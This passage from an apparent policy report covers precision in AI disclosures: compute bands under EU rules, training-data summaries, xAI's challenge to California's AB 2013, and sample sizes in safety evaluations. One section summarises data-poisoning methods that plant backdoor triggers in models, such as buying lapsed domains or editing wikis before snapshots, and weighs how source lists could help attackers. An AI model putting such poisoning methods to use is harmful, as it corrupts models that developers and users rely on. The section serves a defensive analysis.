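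Rounding training compute to two significant figures changes it by at most 5 percent, but for identifying models above a 10²⁵ threshold it works slightly worse than reporting a band whose top is ten times its bottom. Blackwell's theorem allows this because the band can't always be determined from the rounded figure. A model reported at 1.0×10²⁵ might be in the band above or below 10²⁵. With a threshold of 3.2×10²⁵, the bands would misclassify 17 percent of models, while rounding to the nearest power of ten on a logarithmic scale would misclassify none.

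The error rate also depends on how the official reads a rounded figure. The EU presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP, so an official who took "1×10²⁵" literally would conclude that the model doesn't exceed the threshold. Most models reported that way do exceed it. Treating them all as above the threshold would misclassify 0.7 percent of all models, while the literal reading would misclassify 5.9 percent. Real developers may also deliberately stop just below the threshold. If one model in twenty used between 9.5×10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP, rounding to one significant figure would misclassify 5 percent of models even with the best reading.

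On the EU form, developers report compute to national authorities "up to its order of magnitude", in the European Commission's words. This could mean the power of ten in scientific notation, which creates bands running from one power of ten to the next, or it could mean the nearest power of ten. A developer that used 6×10²⁴ FLOP would report 10²⁴ on the first reading and 10²⁵ on the second. The ambiguity does limited harm because the AI Office, which applies the threshold, receives at least two significant figures. Adding a sentence that tells developers to round down to a power of ten would remove the ambiguity.

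Some thresholds depend on the compute of a particular model, so no fixed set of band edges can match them all. According to the law firm Steptoe, a company that modifies someone else's model may become a provider with duties of its own, and the indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. The invented developer's model took 4.3×10²⁵ FLOP, so the limit is 1.4×10²⁵. A national authority that knew only that the original took between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP could only place the limit between 3.3×10²⁴ and 3.3×10²⁵. Knowing the original's compute to one significant figure would narrow that range to between 1.2×10²⁵ and 1.5×10²⁵. The company doing the modifying gets no compute figure through the form, so it has to ask for one or make its own estimate.

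### The error already in the figure

Rounding does little harm if the digits it removes were already unreliable. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept any method of estimating compute if the developer believes its estimate is accurate to within 30 percent. A developer that reports 2.4×10²⁵ FLOP may therefore have used anything from 1.7×10²⁵ to 3.1×10²⁵. The margin is partly for estimates made before training ends. Developers need these estimates because, as Steptoe points out, they must notify the Commission within two weeks of expecting a model to reach the threshold.

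In the illustration, suppose that the true figure is equally likely to be anywhere within 30 percent of the estimate. An official who sees every digit of the estimate misclassifies 2.2 percent of models. Rounding the estimate to one significant figure adds only 0.06 percentage points, because the models it affects are so close to the threshold that the full estimate classified them little better than chance. Rounding to two significant figures adds 0.0006 points, while rounding to the nearest power of ten still adds about 14. Steed and colleagues found a similar pattern in US school funding, where errors already in the data did far more damage than the added noise.

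Extra digits stop adding information once the rounding error is much smaller than the estimating error. A figure rounded to one significant digit can be off by 25 percent at 2×10²⁵ FLOP, but only by 10 percent at 5×10²⁵, so a second digit is useful at the lower value. A third digit adds almost nothing at any size. The European Commission isn't strict about the second digit. In one worked example, it calculates 1.663×10²³ FLOP for a model with 1.54 billion parameters and 18 trillion training tokens, but the accompanying list gives 1.6×10²³, although the figure rounds to 1.7×10²³.

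A regulator could match its bands to this level of accuracy. If it divided each factor of ten into five bands, with edges at 1, 1.6, 2.5, 4.0 and 6.3, every value would be within about 26 percent of the middle of its band. The EU's threshold (10²⁵) and New York's (10²⁶) would both be edges, so the bands would add no errors at either.

As the energy figure for Apertus 1.5 showed, what a developer counts can matter more than how it rounds. Under the guidelines, a developer assessing a model against the threshold includes the computation it used to generate private synthetic training data. If it generates 100 samples and keeps 10, it counts the computation for all 100. It leaves out safety tests, failed experiments, and the training of a larger model whose outputs it uses to train a smaller one. Suppose a developer uses 3×10²⁵ FLOP to train a large model, then 8×10²⁴ FLOP to generate outputs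 from it and train a small model to imitate them. The small model stays below the threshold, although producing its abilities took 3.8×10²⁵ FLOP in total.

Developers also exclude recomputation, in which chips discard intermediate results to save memory and later calculate them again. Repeating the whole forward calculation adds 2 operations per parameter per token to the usual 6. A developer that counted everything its chips did would overstate its compute by a third, which is more than the permitted error.

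### How well outsiders can estimate

Outsiders estimate training compute much less accurately than developers do. *Estimation*, by the research group Epoch AI, describes how its staff fill in missing compute figures in their public database of AI models. If they know the number of parameters and training tokens, they use these to count the operations. Otherwise they multiply the number of chips by the training time, the chips' peak speed and the utilisation, which is the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve. Utilisation is typically 30 to 50 percent for large training runs, so not knowing it can change the estimate by a factor of 1.7. If they lack hardware details too, they compare the model's test scores with those of models whose compute they know.

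Epoch AI gives each training compute estimate one of three confidence levels, each with bounds that should contain the true value 90 percent of the time. The tightest bounds allow an error of up to a factor of 3 either way, the next a factor of 10, and the loosest a factor of 31. OpenAI's GPT-4 is in the loosest class because its estimate rests on secondhand reports of its hardware and training time. Epoch AI set these bounds by its own judgement, not by comparing its estimates with figures that developers later disclosed.

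One old disclosure allows a rough comparison between reported compute and an outsider's estimate. *AI21 Labs* (2024), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, records that the Israeli developer AI21 used 6.00×10²³ FLOP for its model Jurassic-2, which it developed in 8 weeks on 768 Nvidia A100 chips and 2,048 of Google's TPUv4 chips. The peak speeds of these chips are about 3.1×10¹⁴ and 2.8×10¹⁴ operations per second respectively, so at 30 to 50 percent utilisation they would together perform 1.2 to 1.9×10²⁴ operations in 8 weeks. An outsider who knew only the hardware and the time would have overestimated the compute by a factor of two to three, perhaps because some chips ran for only part of the period. AI21's figure also has three significant digits, which imply an accuracy of about 0.1 percent that no ordinary method of estimating compute can provide.

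### Questions that need more digits

Researchers who follow trends lose more from coarse figures than officials who check a threshold do. Suppose a developer triples the compute of its largest model every year, from 2×10²⁴ FLOP to 1.6×10²⁶ after four years. If it reports only powers of ten, the series is 10²⁴, 10²⁴, 10²⁵, 10²⁵, 10²⁶, and growth appears to stop every other year. From the first and last entries, a researcher can conclude only that compute grew between 1.8-fold and 5.6-fold a year. Reporting one significant figure would narrow the range to between 2.8-fold and 3.6-fold.

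Rounding also distorts comparisons between developers. Two models trained with 1.2×10²⁵ and 9.0×10²⁵ FLOP both appear as 10²⁵, while models trained with 9×10²⁴ and 1.1×10²⁵ appear to differ tenfold. Even exact figures may not be comparable for models on opposite sides of the systemic-risk threshold, because the European Commission defines training compute differently for each. For a model without systemic risk, it counts only the operations that directly contribute to updating the parameters. For a model with systemic risk, it counts the cumulative total, including compute used to generate synthetic data.

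An inspector can catch a developer under-reporting only if the reported figure is precise enough to contradict. Suppose the invented developer, which used 4.3×10²⁵ FLOP, claims 2.5×10²⁵. An inspector who learns the number of chips, the running time and the utilisation can closely estimate the true figure. The claim differs from that estimate by more than the permitted 30 percent, so the developer has to explain the gap. If the developer had to report only a power of ten, both figures would appear as 10²⁵, and the inspector would have nothing to challenge.

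Near the threshold, a developer can cheat even if the report must be exact. One that used 1.25×10²⁵ FLOP could report 9.7×10²⁴ and stay within the margin. More digits won't help the inspector detect this, but the developer's calculations might, and the guidelines require developers to document their method, assumptions and uncertainties. A regulator could also require notification as soon as the estimate plus 30 percent reaches the threshold, which happens at about 7.7×10²⁴. In the illustration, that rule would catch every model that the estimates had wrongly placed below the threshold, about 1 percent of the total, but it would also wrongly flag nearly 3 percent.

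### Why developers keep compute secret

Few developers publish their training compute to even one significant digit. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 kinds of information. Only IBM and Writer, which both sell mainly to businesses, disclosed the compute for their final training run. The most secretive developers made the models that probably used the most compute, according to Epoch AI's estimates. For 27 of the 100 items, Anthropic replied that the information was proprietary, citing its competitive advantage and intellectual property.

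Google gave fuller reasons, which Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* reproduces. Its main argument was that competitors could work out its proprietary approach by combining a compute figure with the parameters, architecture and training data summary that the index also requested. It added that "bad actors" could do the same, and that reverse engineering might expose security weaknesses. Google thought the risk outweighed the benefit of publishing the numbers. It also called cumulative compute an "increasingly flawed proxy" for a model's capabilities or risks, because developers keep finding more efficient methods. It withheld the model's cost too, since that could reveal its research investments and product plans.

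The argument about composition is sound. AI21 disclosed a training set of 1.2 trillion tokens for Jurassic-2. Dividing the training compute, 6.00×10²³ FLOP, by six times the number of tokens gives about 83 billion parameters, if the model was dense and AI21 used each token once. Rounding the compute to the one significant figure the index required wouldn't have changed this estimate, because the result would still be 6×10²³.

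Google may have understated its point about efficiency. The European Commission also calls compute an imperfect proxy for capability. If two developers can reach the same capability with very different amounts of compute, the compute figure is less useful for judging danger but more useful to a rival. The rival can test the model's abilities from outside, so it needs only the compute figure to work out how efficiently the developer trained the model.

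A breakdown of spending would reveal more. According to Wan and colleagues, IBM estimated that its Granite 3 8B model cost $10 million, with $4 million spent on data processing and $2 million each on searching for good training settings, the final pre-training run, and post-training. A similar breakdown for a leading model could show rivals where its developer expected progress to come from.

A company that discloses alone also gives its rivals information and gets none in return, so it has reason to refuse a voluntary request even if it would accept a common rule. The number of companies that prepared their own reports for the index fell from 14 in 2024 to 7 in 2025. IBM and Writer have disclosed and stayed in business, but they have less to lose than the leading developers. Writer put the total cost of its model at $7 to 8 million, far below the scale at which the leading developers compete.

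Google's security claim is the weakest part of its case. Google doesn't explain how an attacker would use a count of operations, and it's hard to think of a way that doesn't depend on much more sensitive information. A list of data sources is different because it might help someone plant corrupted documents in them, as Google argues elsewhere in its answers.

Wan and colleagues point out that even AI21, which had one of the three highest scores in 2025, became more secretive about compute. Stanford CRFM's *AI21 Transparency Report* records its 2025 answer on compute as "Not Disclosed", with no reason given. The new answer concerns a different model, Jamba 1.6, and the Jurassic-2 figures are still public, so AI21 didn't quite withdraw its earlier disclosure, but it stopped reporting a kind of figure that it used to report.

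The gaps in the Jamba answers fit Google's argument, whatever AI21's reasons for them. AI21 released the model's weights and disclosed that its larger version has 398 billion parameters, of which 94 billion are active. When the index asked for the size of the training data, AI21 gave the size of the model instead, and it also withheld the training compute. Because the active parameter count is public, anyone who learned either the training compute or the number of training tokens could estimate the other.

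### What a rival would learn from the exact figure

The harm from disclosing an exact figure depends on how much it would add to what rivals already know. Google disclosed that it trained Gemini 2.5 Pro on its TPUv5p chips, in multiple groups of 8,960. Suppose a rival guesses that Google used between two and eight groups for one to six months, with each chip running at 40 percent of its peak speed of about 4.6×10¹⁴ operations per second. That gives 8.5×10²⁴ to 2×10²⁶ FLOP, a 24-fold range. Disclosing a band from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ would narrow the range to tenfold. Disclosing a figure with one or two significant digits would narrow it to roughly the developer's own estimating error.

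By itself, even the exact compute figure reveals only the product of parameters and tokens. If a rival used Li's method to estimate that the invented developer's model has between 130 billion and 1.2 trillion parameters, a compute figure of 4.3×10²⁵ would imply between 6 and 55 trillion training tokens, which is too wide a range to copy a training plan from. The figure becomes dangerous when the rival also learns the number of parameters or tokens, as it might from the developer's own announcements.

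The rival would learn more about efficiency. If it had needed 8×10²⁵ FLOP to build a model of similar ability, the exact figure would show that the developer used about half as much. The rival still wouldn't know how, but it would know that a reduction of that size was possible and worth looking for. If it saw only the band from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶, the developer might be anywhere from eight times as efficient as the rival to slightly less efficient. A researcher studying whether AI is becoming cheaper to train would need the same precision as the rival, because their questions are nearly the same.

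## Training data: what size bands and source lists show

Rivals, newspapers and safety researchers all read the same version of the EU's public summary of training data. The drafters therefore couldn't give some groups more detail than others, although they did so on the Model Documentation Form.

### What the EU template requires

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets three size bands for each type of content.

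| Content | Lowest band | Middle band | Top band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Under 1 billion tokens | 1 billion to 10 trillion | Over 10 trillion |
| Images | Under 1 million | 1 million to 1 billion | Over 1 billion |
| Audio | Under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million | Over 1 million |
| Video | Under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million | Over 1 million |

The developer adds up the data left after cleaning from all its sources. The Commission doesn't require it to disclose how much came from each source, because that could reveal trade secrets.

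The template requires more detail about some sources than others. A developer must name each large public dataset (one that makes up more than 3 percent of its public data of some type) and link to it if possible. For data licensed from rights holders, it only has to say that it has such licences and what type of content they cover, since the rights holders already know about the deal. It must name other private datasets only if they are publicly known. If it trained on its users' data, it must describe the services that collected that data, and if it trained on text generated by another company's AI model, it must name the model.

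Scraped websites get the most space. The developer names its crawlers (the programs that copy web pages), describes how they treat paywalls and opt-out signals, and gives the months they ran. It then lists the top 10 percent of domains by the amount of content it took from each. A small firm lists at most 1,000 domains.

How much of the data this list covers depends on how unevenly the text is spread across domains. Suppose the invented developer took half as much text from its second-largest domain as from its largest, a third as much from the next, and so on down to the last of its 60,000 domains. The 6,000 domains it has to list would then supply 80 percent of the scraped text. A small firm with the same data would list 1,000 domains, which would supply 65 percent. A researcher could learn a lot from either list about the languages and subjects in the data, but nine out of ten owners of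 the scraped sites wouldn't find their site on the longer one. The European Commission recommends, but does not require, that developers tell people with a legitimate interest, on request, whether they scraped a particular domain.

### How much a size band tells

Maynard's *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* compared 11 entries in July 2026. Six reported more than 10 trillion text tokens, five reported between 1 billion and 10 trillion, and none reported less. SmolLM3, an open model with three billion parameters, was in the top band with Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

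Information theory measures in bits how much a reader learns from such an answer. One bit is what the reader learns from a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If a share p₁ of the models falls in the first band, p₂ in the second and so on, the average is

information = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

Shares of 6/11 and 5/11 give an entropy of 0.99 bits, compared with 1.58 bits for three equally full bands. Three of the entries are versions of Microsoft's Phi models, and counting them as one lowers the entropy to 0.92 bits.

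More entries are unlikely to raise it much, because hardly any language model can fall in the lowest band. A developer training on a billion tokens would need a model of 17 trillion parameters to reach the general-purpose threshold of 10²³ FLOP in one pass, or 1.7 trillion parameters with ten passes. The lowest band suits image models that learn from short captions, and companies that modify someone else's model, since they report only the data they added. Everyone else has two text bands to choose from, which can convey at most one bit.

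The size bands don't distinguish the most capable models from one another. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.5, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Meta's Muse Spark are all in the top band for every type of data: text, images, audio and video. Top-coding removes detail about the highest incomes in the US survey in the same way.

The questions about sources distinguish models better than the size bands do. Maynard lists seven models whose developers answered all six questions about whether they used public datasets, licensed data, other private data, their own crawlers, user data and synthetic data. The pattern of answers carries 2.1 bits of information, against 0.9 for the text size band on the same seven models. Models with the same six answers are also in the same band, so the band adds no information to the pattern. But Meta, OpenAI and xAI answered yes to all six, so the source questions don't separate the leading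 developers either. Google answered only three of the six.

Safety researchers can still use the text band to estimate a model's minimum training compute if they know its parameter count. A dense model with 200 billion parameters and more than 10 trillion tokens of training text must have taken at least 1.2×10²⁵ FLOP to train, assuming its developer used all of the text. This is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk, whatever the developer says about its compute. The same band implies a minimum of only 1.8×10²³ FLOP for a model with three billion parameters.

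Narrower bands would help rivals somewhat. Suppose a rival has learned that the invented developer used 4.3×10²⁵ FLOP. The existing top band starts at 10 trillion tokens, so the rival can already work out that the model has at most about 720 billion parameters. With a band of 10 to 30 trillion, it could also work out that the model has at least about 240 billion. That would be a real gain, but only for a rival that has the compute figure. Few safety questions depend on whether a developer used 18 or 28 trillion tokens, so narrower size bands seem a poor use of whatever disclosure developers will tolerate.

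### What developers have published

The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, finds and grades the summaries. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes how it does this. An evaluator asks up to 242 questions about a summary and scores each answer 1, ½ or 0, and a second person checks the scores. The lab's *Methodology* gives each question a weight from 1 to 25. The weighted scores produce one percentage for transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and another for usefulness (whether people can find the document, understand it and act on it).

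The first five summaries, from January 2026, varied widely.

| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 92.9% | 97.1% |
| Bielik v3 11B | 88.0% | 71.1% |
| Bria 3.2 | 87.0% | 94.7% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| Phi-4 | 33.3% | 24.5% |

In the Phi-4 document, Microsoft addressed whether it had trained on public data only with an assurance that it follows the laws on personal information. Blankvoort and colleagues weren't sure that Microsoft meant the document as its legally required summary.

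A developer can score high by filling in the template well, even if readers learn little from its summary. For data size, the evaluators check that the developer ticked one box or gave an approximate figure, so ticking "more than 10 trillion" counts as complete. They assume that the answers are correct unless something in the summary contradicts them. They also leave out questions that don't apply, so Apertus and Bria, which used no crawlers of their own, got full marks for the section on scraping. A developer with simple sources can therefore earn a high grade more easily than one that uses every kind of source.

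Even so, the scores reflect real gaps. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that in August no developer had listed the specific websites it crawled, although the template requires this. Most said they had used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but not which of its dated versions, so nobody could look up which pages that version contained. Mistral hadn't named its crawlers, so site owners couldn't block them. Some companies wrote only that they "may" filter illegal content.

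The count has since grown. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* lists 80 summaries, 64 of them graded, and 46 models for which the Lab could find no summary. Only 11 of the 64 graded summaries have a B+ or better for usefulness, none of them from a developer of the most capable models. Twenty-seven have a D+ or worse, including every graded summary from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The Lab calls its list of missing summaries preliminary, and some of those models may not need their own. For example, the Lab could find no summary for GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI might be entitled to rely on the one for GPT-5.6 Luna if Sol is a modest variation on Luna.

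### Matching detail to purpose

Better answers to the template would still only describe the dataset, and a description can't settle whether a particular document is in it. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts disclosures into two levels, documentation and access. Documentation covers the data themselves and how the developer obtained them. Access can mean a service that answers yes or no when asked whether a given document is in the data, a sample or other part of the data, or the whole dataset. The paper then works out the least disclosure that each purpose requires.

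| Purpose | Minimum disclosure |
|---|---|
| Learn whether the data include personal information | Documentation |
| Learn whether they include a particular person's name or likeness | Yes/no query |
| Judge whether they represent a population fairly | A sample or the whole dataset |
| Learn whether they include a particular copyrighted work | Yes/no query |
| Learn whether the developer obtained licences | Documentation |
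| Get assurance that the developer kept test questions out | Documentation |
| Check for particular test questions | Yes/no query |
| Learn whether forced or child labour produced the data | Documentation |

Shen and colleagues find that existing rules mostly require documentation, even where documentation isn't enough to achieve lawmakers' aims. An artist who reads that a dataset contains copyrighted images, as most large image datasets do, still doesn't know whether it contains hers. No current policy requires a service that would give her a yes or no answer. The Commission's recommendation on scraped domains comes closest, but it is voluntary and covers websites rather than individual works.

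The minimum in the table is enough only if the developer tells the truth. Verifying an answer often requires a higher level of access. Outsiders can't reliably do it by questioning the model, because a model can learn from a document without reproducing it, and can sometimes produce a passage that was never in its training data. Shen and colleagues compare this with food labels. In 1994 US officials tested random samples and found that 48 percent of products misstated their vitamin A and C content, yet the agencies later gave up random testing. Food labels are easier to verify than training data, because anyone with a laboratory can measure the vitamins in a product.

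### Three safety questions

The same approach works for questions about dangerous models, such as whether a developer removed hazardous material like detailed papers on making pathogens more transmissible. The EU summary may not mention this, because its section on filtering covers content that is illegal under EU law, such as child sexual abuse material and terrorist content, and a published virology paper is usually legal.

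A short description, such as one naming the broad subjects filtered and the share of documents removed, would show whether the developer tried to filter out hazardous documents. It is harder to establish whether the filter worked. An overseer with a list of 2,000 papers that should be gone can use a yes/no service to count how many remain, but the service won't find hazardous documents that the overseer doesn't know about.

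A random sample is a weak check for rare hazardous documents. At 1,000 tokens per document, the invented developer's 18 trillion tokens make 18 billion documents. Suppose an inspector reads a million of them at random and finds nothing hazardous. If a share p of the documents were hazardous, the chance of that result would be (1 − p)^1,000,000, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 3 in a million. The inspector can therefore be 95 percent confident only that fewer than about 54,000 hazardous documents remain. To do better, she would have to run her own filter over the whole dataset, or have someone she trusts run it. Sampling works much better for measuring common features, such as the share of text in each language.

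Too much detail about the filter could help an attacker. If the developer has released the model's weights, anyone can train the model further, and a precise list of the excluded data would show an attacker what to add. Naming only broad subjects reveals much less, because an attacker would already expect a careful developer to filter pathogen research.

Test questions in the training data are another problem, since a model may do well on questions it has already seen. If the test measures dangerous knowledge, leaked questions make the model look more dangerous than it is, but if it measures whether the model refuses harmful requests, they make it look safer. Safety groups and AI researchers have told a US appeals court that undisclosed data can hide this kind of contamination, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026).

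Suppose a model complies with 20 of 500 harmful requests, a failure rate of 4 percent. Of the 500 requests, 200 were in its training data. An evaluator wants the failure rate for the other 300.

| What the developer discloses about the overlap | Failure rate on unseen requests |
|---|---|
| "Some requests may have been in the data" | Anything from 0 to 100% |
| Between a quarter and a half of the requests | At most 8% |
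| Exactly 200 requests | At most 6.7% |
| Which 200 requests | The exact rate |

The limits assume the worst case, in which all 20 failures were on unseen requests. A band is therefore enough for an evaluator who accepts any failure rate below 10 percent, but one who requires a rate below 5 percent needs to know which requests the model had seen. Even the band depends on an honest and thorough search, and the developer has to decide whether a translated or reworded request counts as a match.

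If evaluators send secret test questions to a developer to ask whether they are in the training data, the developer could then train on them. A trusted third party could instead hold both the questions and the data and check for matches. Shen and colleagues suggest more research on cryptographic methods, which might let evaluators and developers compare their documents without revealing them.

The last question is whether someone has planted documents in the training data to corrupt the model. If investigators discover that an attacker controlled a website for three months, they need to know which developers copied it during that time. They can't learn this from a statement that the data include "news and forums", but a yes or no answer from each developer about that domain and period is enough. Finding an attack that nobody has reported yet requires access to the data, and even then investigators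 may miss a well-disguised document among 18 billion.

### Would naming the domains help an attacker?

Poisoning experiments give some support to Google's worry that attackers could use a list of data sources. In some experiments, a few hundred planted documents among many billions of tokens of ordinary text were enough to make a model misbehave whenever a prompt contained a secret phrase. Researchers have also shown that attackers can buy lapsed domains that a public dataset still links to, or edit a public wiki just before a scheduled snapshot.

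Because an attack needs so few documents, an attacker has little reason to prefer a large site. If domain sizes follow the pattern above, 300 documents of 1,000 tokens each would make up only about 1 percent of the smallest of the invented developer's 60,000 domains. An attacker could use that site as well as a large one, but a list of the 6,000 largest domains would omit it.

Attackers can also guess many of the sources. Developers have obvious reasons to scrape encyclopedias, code repositories and large discussion forums, and anyone can browse Common Crawl. A website's owner can check its visitor logs for a developer's crawler, if the crawler identifies itself. The developer publishes the list when it releases the model, after gathering the data, so an attacker could use the list only against a later model.

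The list would help an attacker most with obscure sites that a developer scrapes repeatedly. If one of the 6,000 domains lapsed, an attacker could buy it and wait for the developer's next visit. The developer can guard against this by checking whether a domain has changed hands before scraping it again. Small, carefully chosen sources are more sensitive, because a developer may train on them several times or use them late in training, when a few documents can matter more. It would make sense to let developers describe these sources publicly by category and give the names to a regulator.

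The case for keeping the names of large websites secret is therefore weaker than Google claims. An attacker learns little from the names, and outsiders can use them to check whether any of the sites has been compromised. But outsiders can't answer most questions about poisoning from a list of large sites, because the compromised site may well be a small one.

A yes/no service would cover small sites too, but an unrestricted one would let a rival reconstruct the whole list. A rival with the names of 30 million domains that could ask about 100 of them per second would have every answer in three and a half days. Jarmin and colleagues describe this reconstruction problem for statistical databases. The developer could instead answer only people who prove they control the domain they ask about. Each owner would learn only whether their own domain is on the list, and a rival would need the help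 of thousands of owners to assemble the list. Investigators of a poisoning attack could send their questions through a regulator.

### xAI's case against California

The lawsuit over California's AB 2013 is mainly concerned with disclosure to rivals rather than attackers. *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) argues that xAI's dataset sources, dataset sizes and cleaning methods are all trade secrets. According to xAI, rivals who knew its sources would immediately acquire the ones they lacked. The motion gives the example of a company that builds a better legal model by training on legal documents from less obvious websites as well as from the courts' own. xAI also argues that sizes would help rivals find gaps in their own data, and that cleaning methods would show them what it considers worth keeping. It believes consumers would gain little from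 the disclosures because they care about how well a model works.

xAI draws three constitutional objections from this. It argues that forcing it to publish trade secrets takes its property without compensation, that making it describe its data compels it to speak, and that the law is too vague. On vagueness, it says the law never defines a "dataset" or how general a "high-level" summary may be, so a cautious developer would have to disclose more than the law requires.

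The claim is most persuasive for named sources, since a rival could act on a name at once. It is weak for size because AB 2013 accepts general ranges, and by July 2026 xAI had itself reported to the EU that Grok 4.5 was in the top band for all four types of content. In the same summary, xAI answered yes to all six source questions, apparently without giving rivals anything they could use.

California replied in February 2026 that the law requires companies to disclose only factual and commercial information, not trade secrets, according to MLex's *California opposes xAI's injunction against AI data disclosure law* (2026). On 4 March Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. He still saw a "distinct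 possibility" that the company would win, as quoted in MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026), but an injunction requires a greater likelihood.

xAI appealed. California's brief, quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026), calls the summaries "classic commercial speech" that helps people choose between products. US courts generally allow governments more freedom to regulate that kind of speech. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, supports the state. In its view, set out in Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), the law doesn't appear to burden xAI's speech unduly.

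Popular AI (2026) reports in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* that the Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November 2026 and had published no decision by 28 November. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court is deciding only whether xAI should get temporary relief. The duty to publish remains in force, and the constitutional questions will still be open whichever side wins the appeal.

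The ruling could affect more than training data. According to *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026), xAI's speech argument would also threaten California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act if it succeeded. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts share this concern. Lawmakers can avoid the property argument more easily. SB 53 lets developers remove trade secrets from what they publish, and a law can require developers to give sensitive details to a regulator instead of the public.

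Sokhansanj argues that xAI's property claim against AB 2013 depends on how much detail the law requires. OpenAI and Anthropic have already posted general summaries. According to Popular AI, OpenAI's summary groups the data behind all its systems into broad sources, such as public material, partners, users and synthetic data, and dates the start of collection to around 2018. If California accepts this level of detail, xAI will struggle to show that it would lose a trade secret by complying.

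But a summary that general is of little use to an overseer, because it doesn't show whether the developer filtered hazardous material, kept test questions out of the training data or scraped a compromised site. If California demanded more detail, developers would have reason to resist even without the trade-secret argument. Shen and colleagues point out that penalties under the state law most likely to apply reach only $2,500 per violation, while an honest answer about copyrighted or personal data could lead to a much more expensive lawsuit. A fixed form like the EU's would at least remove the vagueness that xAI complains about, because developers would know which boxes to tick. California could also use such a form to ask, yes or no, whether developers filtered hazardous material and excluded test questions, without requiring them to name any sources.

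## Safety evaluations: which details a claim depends on

A safety evaluation is harder to coarsen than a yes or no answer about filtered data. Its report combines several facts. A developer can make each one less precise separately, and an overseer needs some of them much more than others.

Suppose the invented developer wants to show that its model can't help a novice work out why a virology experiment failed. Before testing, it decides that a score below 25 percent would rule this danger out, because science students with no special training score about 25 percent on such questions. The model answers 18 of 100 questions correctly, and the developer reports that the danger is absent.

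| Part of the report | In full | Coarsened | What the reader can no longer judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tested | Troubleshooting virology experiments for a novice | "Biology" | Whether the test concerns a real danger |
| Test items | All 100 questions and answers | One question, partly redacted | Whether the other questions are relevant and the answer key correct |
| Number of items and attempts | 100 questions, one attempt each | "An extensive test" | Whether luck could explain the score |
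| Effort to draw out the ability | Prompts, tools, hours spent, safeguards switched off | "Standard prompting" | Whether better testers would get a higher score |
| Score | 18 percent | "Under 20 percent" | How far the score is below the threshold |
| Threshold | 25 percent, set before the test | "Our internal threshold" | Whether the score is low enough |
| Verdict | No expert-level help with virology | "Suitable for release" | Which danger the developer ruled out |

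### How many questions a claim needs

Even the full version of this report doesn't support the developer's verdict. The 100 questions are a sample, and another sample would have given a somewhat different score. A score of 18 percent on 100 questions has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 12 to 27 percent, so the true success rate could be above the threshold. With 180 correct answers out of 1,000, the interval would be about 16 to 20 percent, and the claim would hold.

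Let T be the threshold and p the score, both written as fractions. The whole interval lies below the threshold if the number of questions is more than

3.84 × T(1 − T) / (T − p)²

The term T(1 − T) is the variance of a single answer when the true success rate is T. The 3.84 is the square of 1.96, the number of standard deviations that a 95 percent interval extends either way. With a threshold of 25 percent, the developer needs about 150 questions if the score is 18 percent and about 7,200 if it is 24 percent.

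The developer can therefore coarsen both the score and the number of questions without weakening the claim, as long as it doesn't remove either.

| What the developer publishes | Highest success rate in the interval | Is "below 25 percent" supported? |
|---|---|---|
| 18 percent on 1,000 questions | 20.5 percent | Yes |
| 15 to 20 percent on 1,000 questions | 23 percent | Yes |
| 18 percent on "more than 500 questions" | 22 percent | Yes |
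| 18 percent, with no number of questions | 31 percent if there were 50 questions, 20.5 percent if there were 1,000 | The reader can't tell |

Disclosing the number of questions in a test doesn't reveal their content. An attacker can't use the number, and a rival learns at most how much work went into the test. But nobody can check the verdict without it, so an overseer loses much more when it is left out than when the score is given only as a range.

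Developers often let a model attempt each question several times, so the total number of answers can exaggerate the size of the test. Suppose the invented developer asks 100 questions ten times each and reports 1,000 answers. If the model always answers a given question the same way, the repeats add no information. Statisticians measure the similarity between answers to the same question with a correlation ρ between 0 and 1. For m attempts per question, they divide the number of answers by 1 + (m − 1)ρ to get the equivalent number of independent answers. If ρ is 0.5, the 1,000 answers are equivalent to about 180 independent ones, just enough for the claim. If ρ is 0.8, they are equivalent to about 120, which is too few.

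Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an early model, shows how this can confuse readers. Kaur (2026) examines the report in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Anthropic stated that 4 of 328 prompts led to a response more harmful than a standard refusal. It had sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in total, but didn't state how many were harmful. If each of the four prompts produced between one and five harmful responses, and no other prompt produced any, the rate per response was between 0.24 and 1.2 percent. This is the rate that matters to users, because they see responses.

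The number of attempts also matters because an attacker can try again. If a model has an 18 percent chance of completing a task on each independent attempt, it has an 86 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten. A reader needs to know whether the published score is for one attempt or the best of several.

### When the model does nothing dangerous

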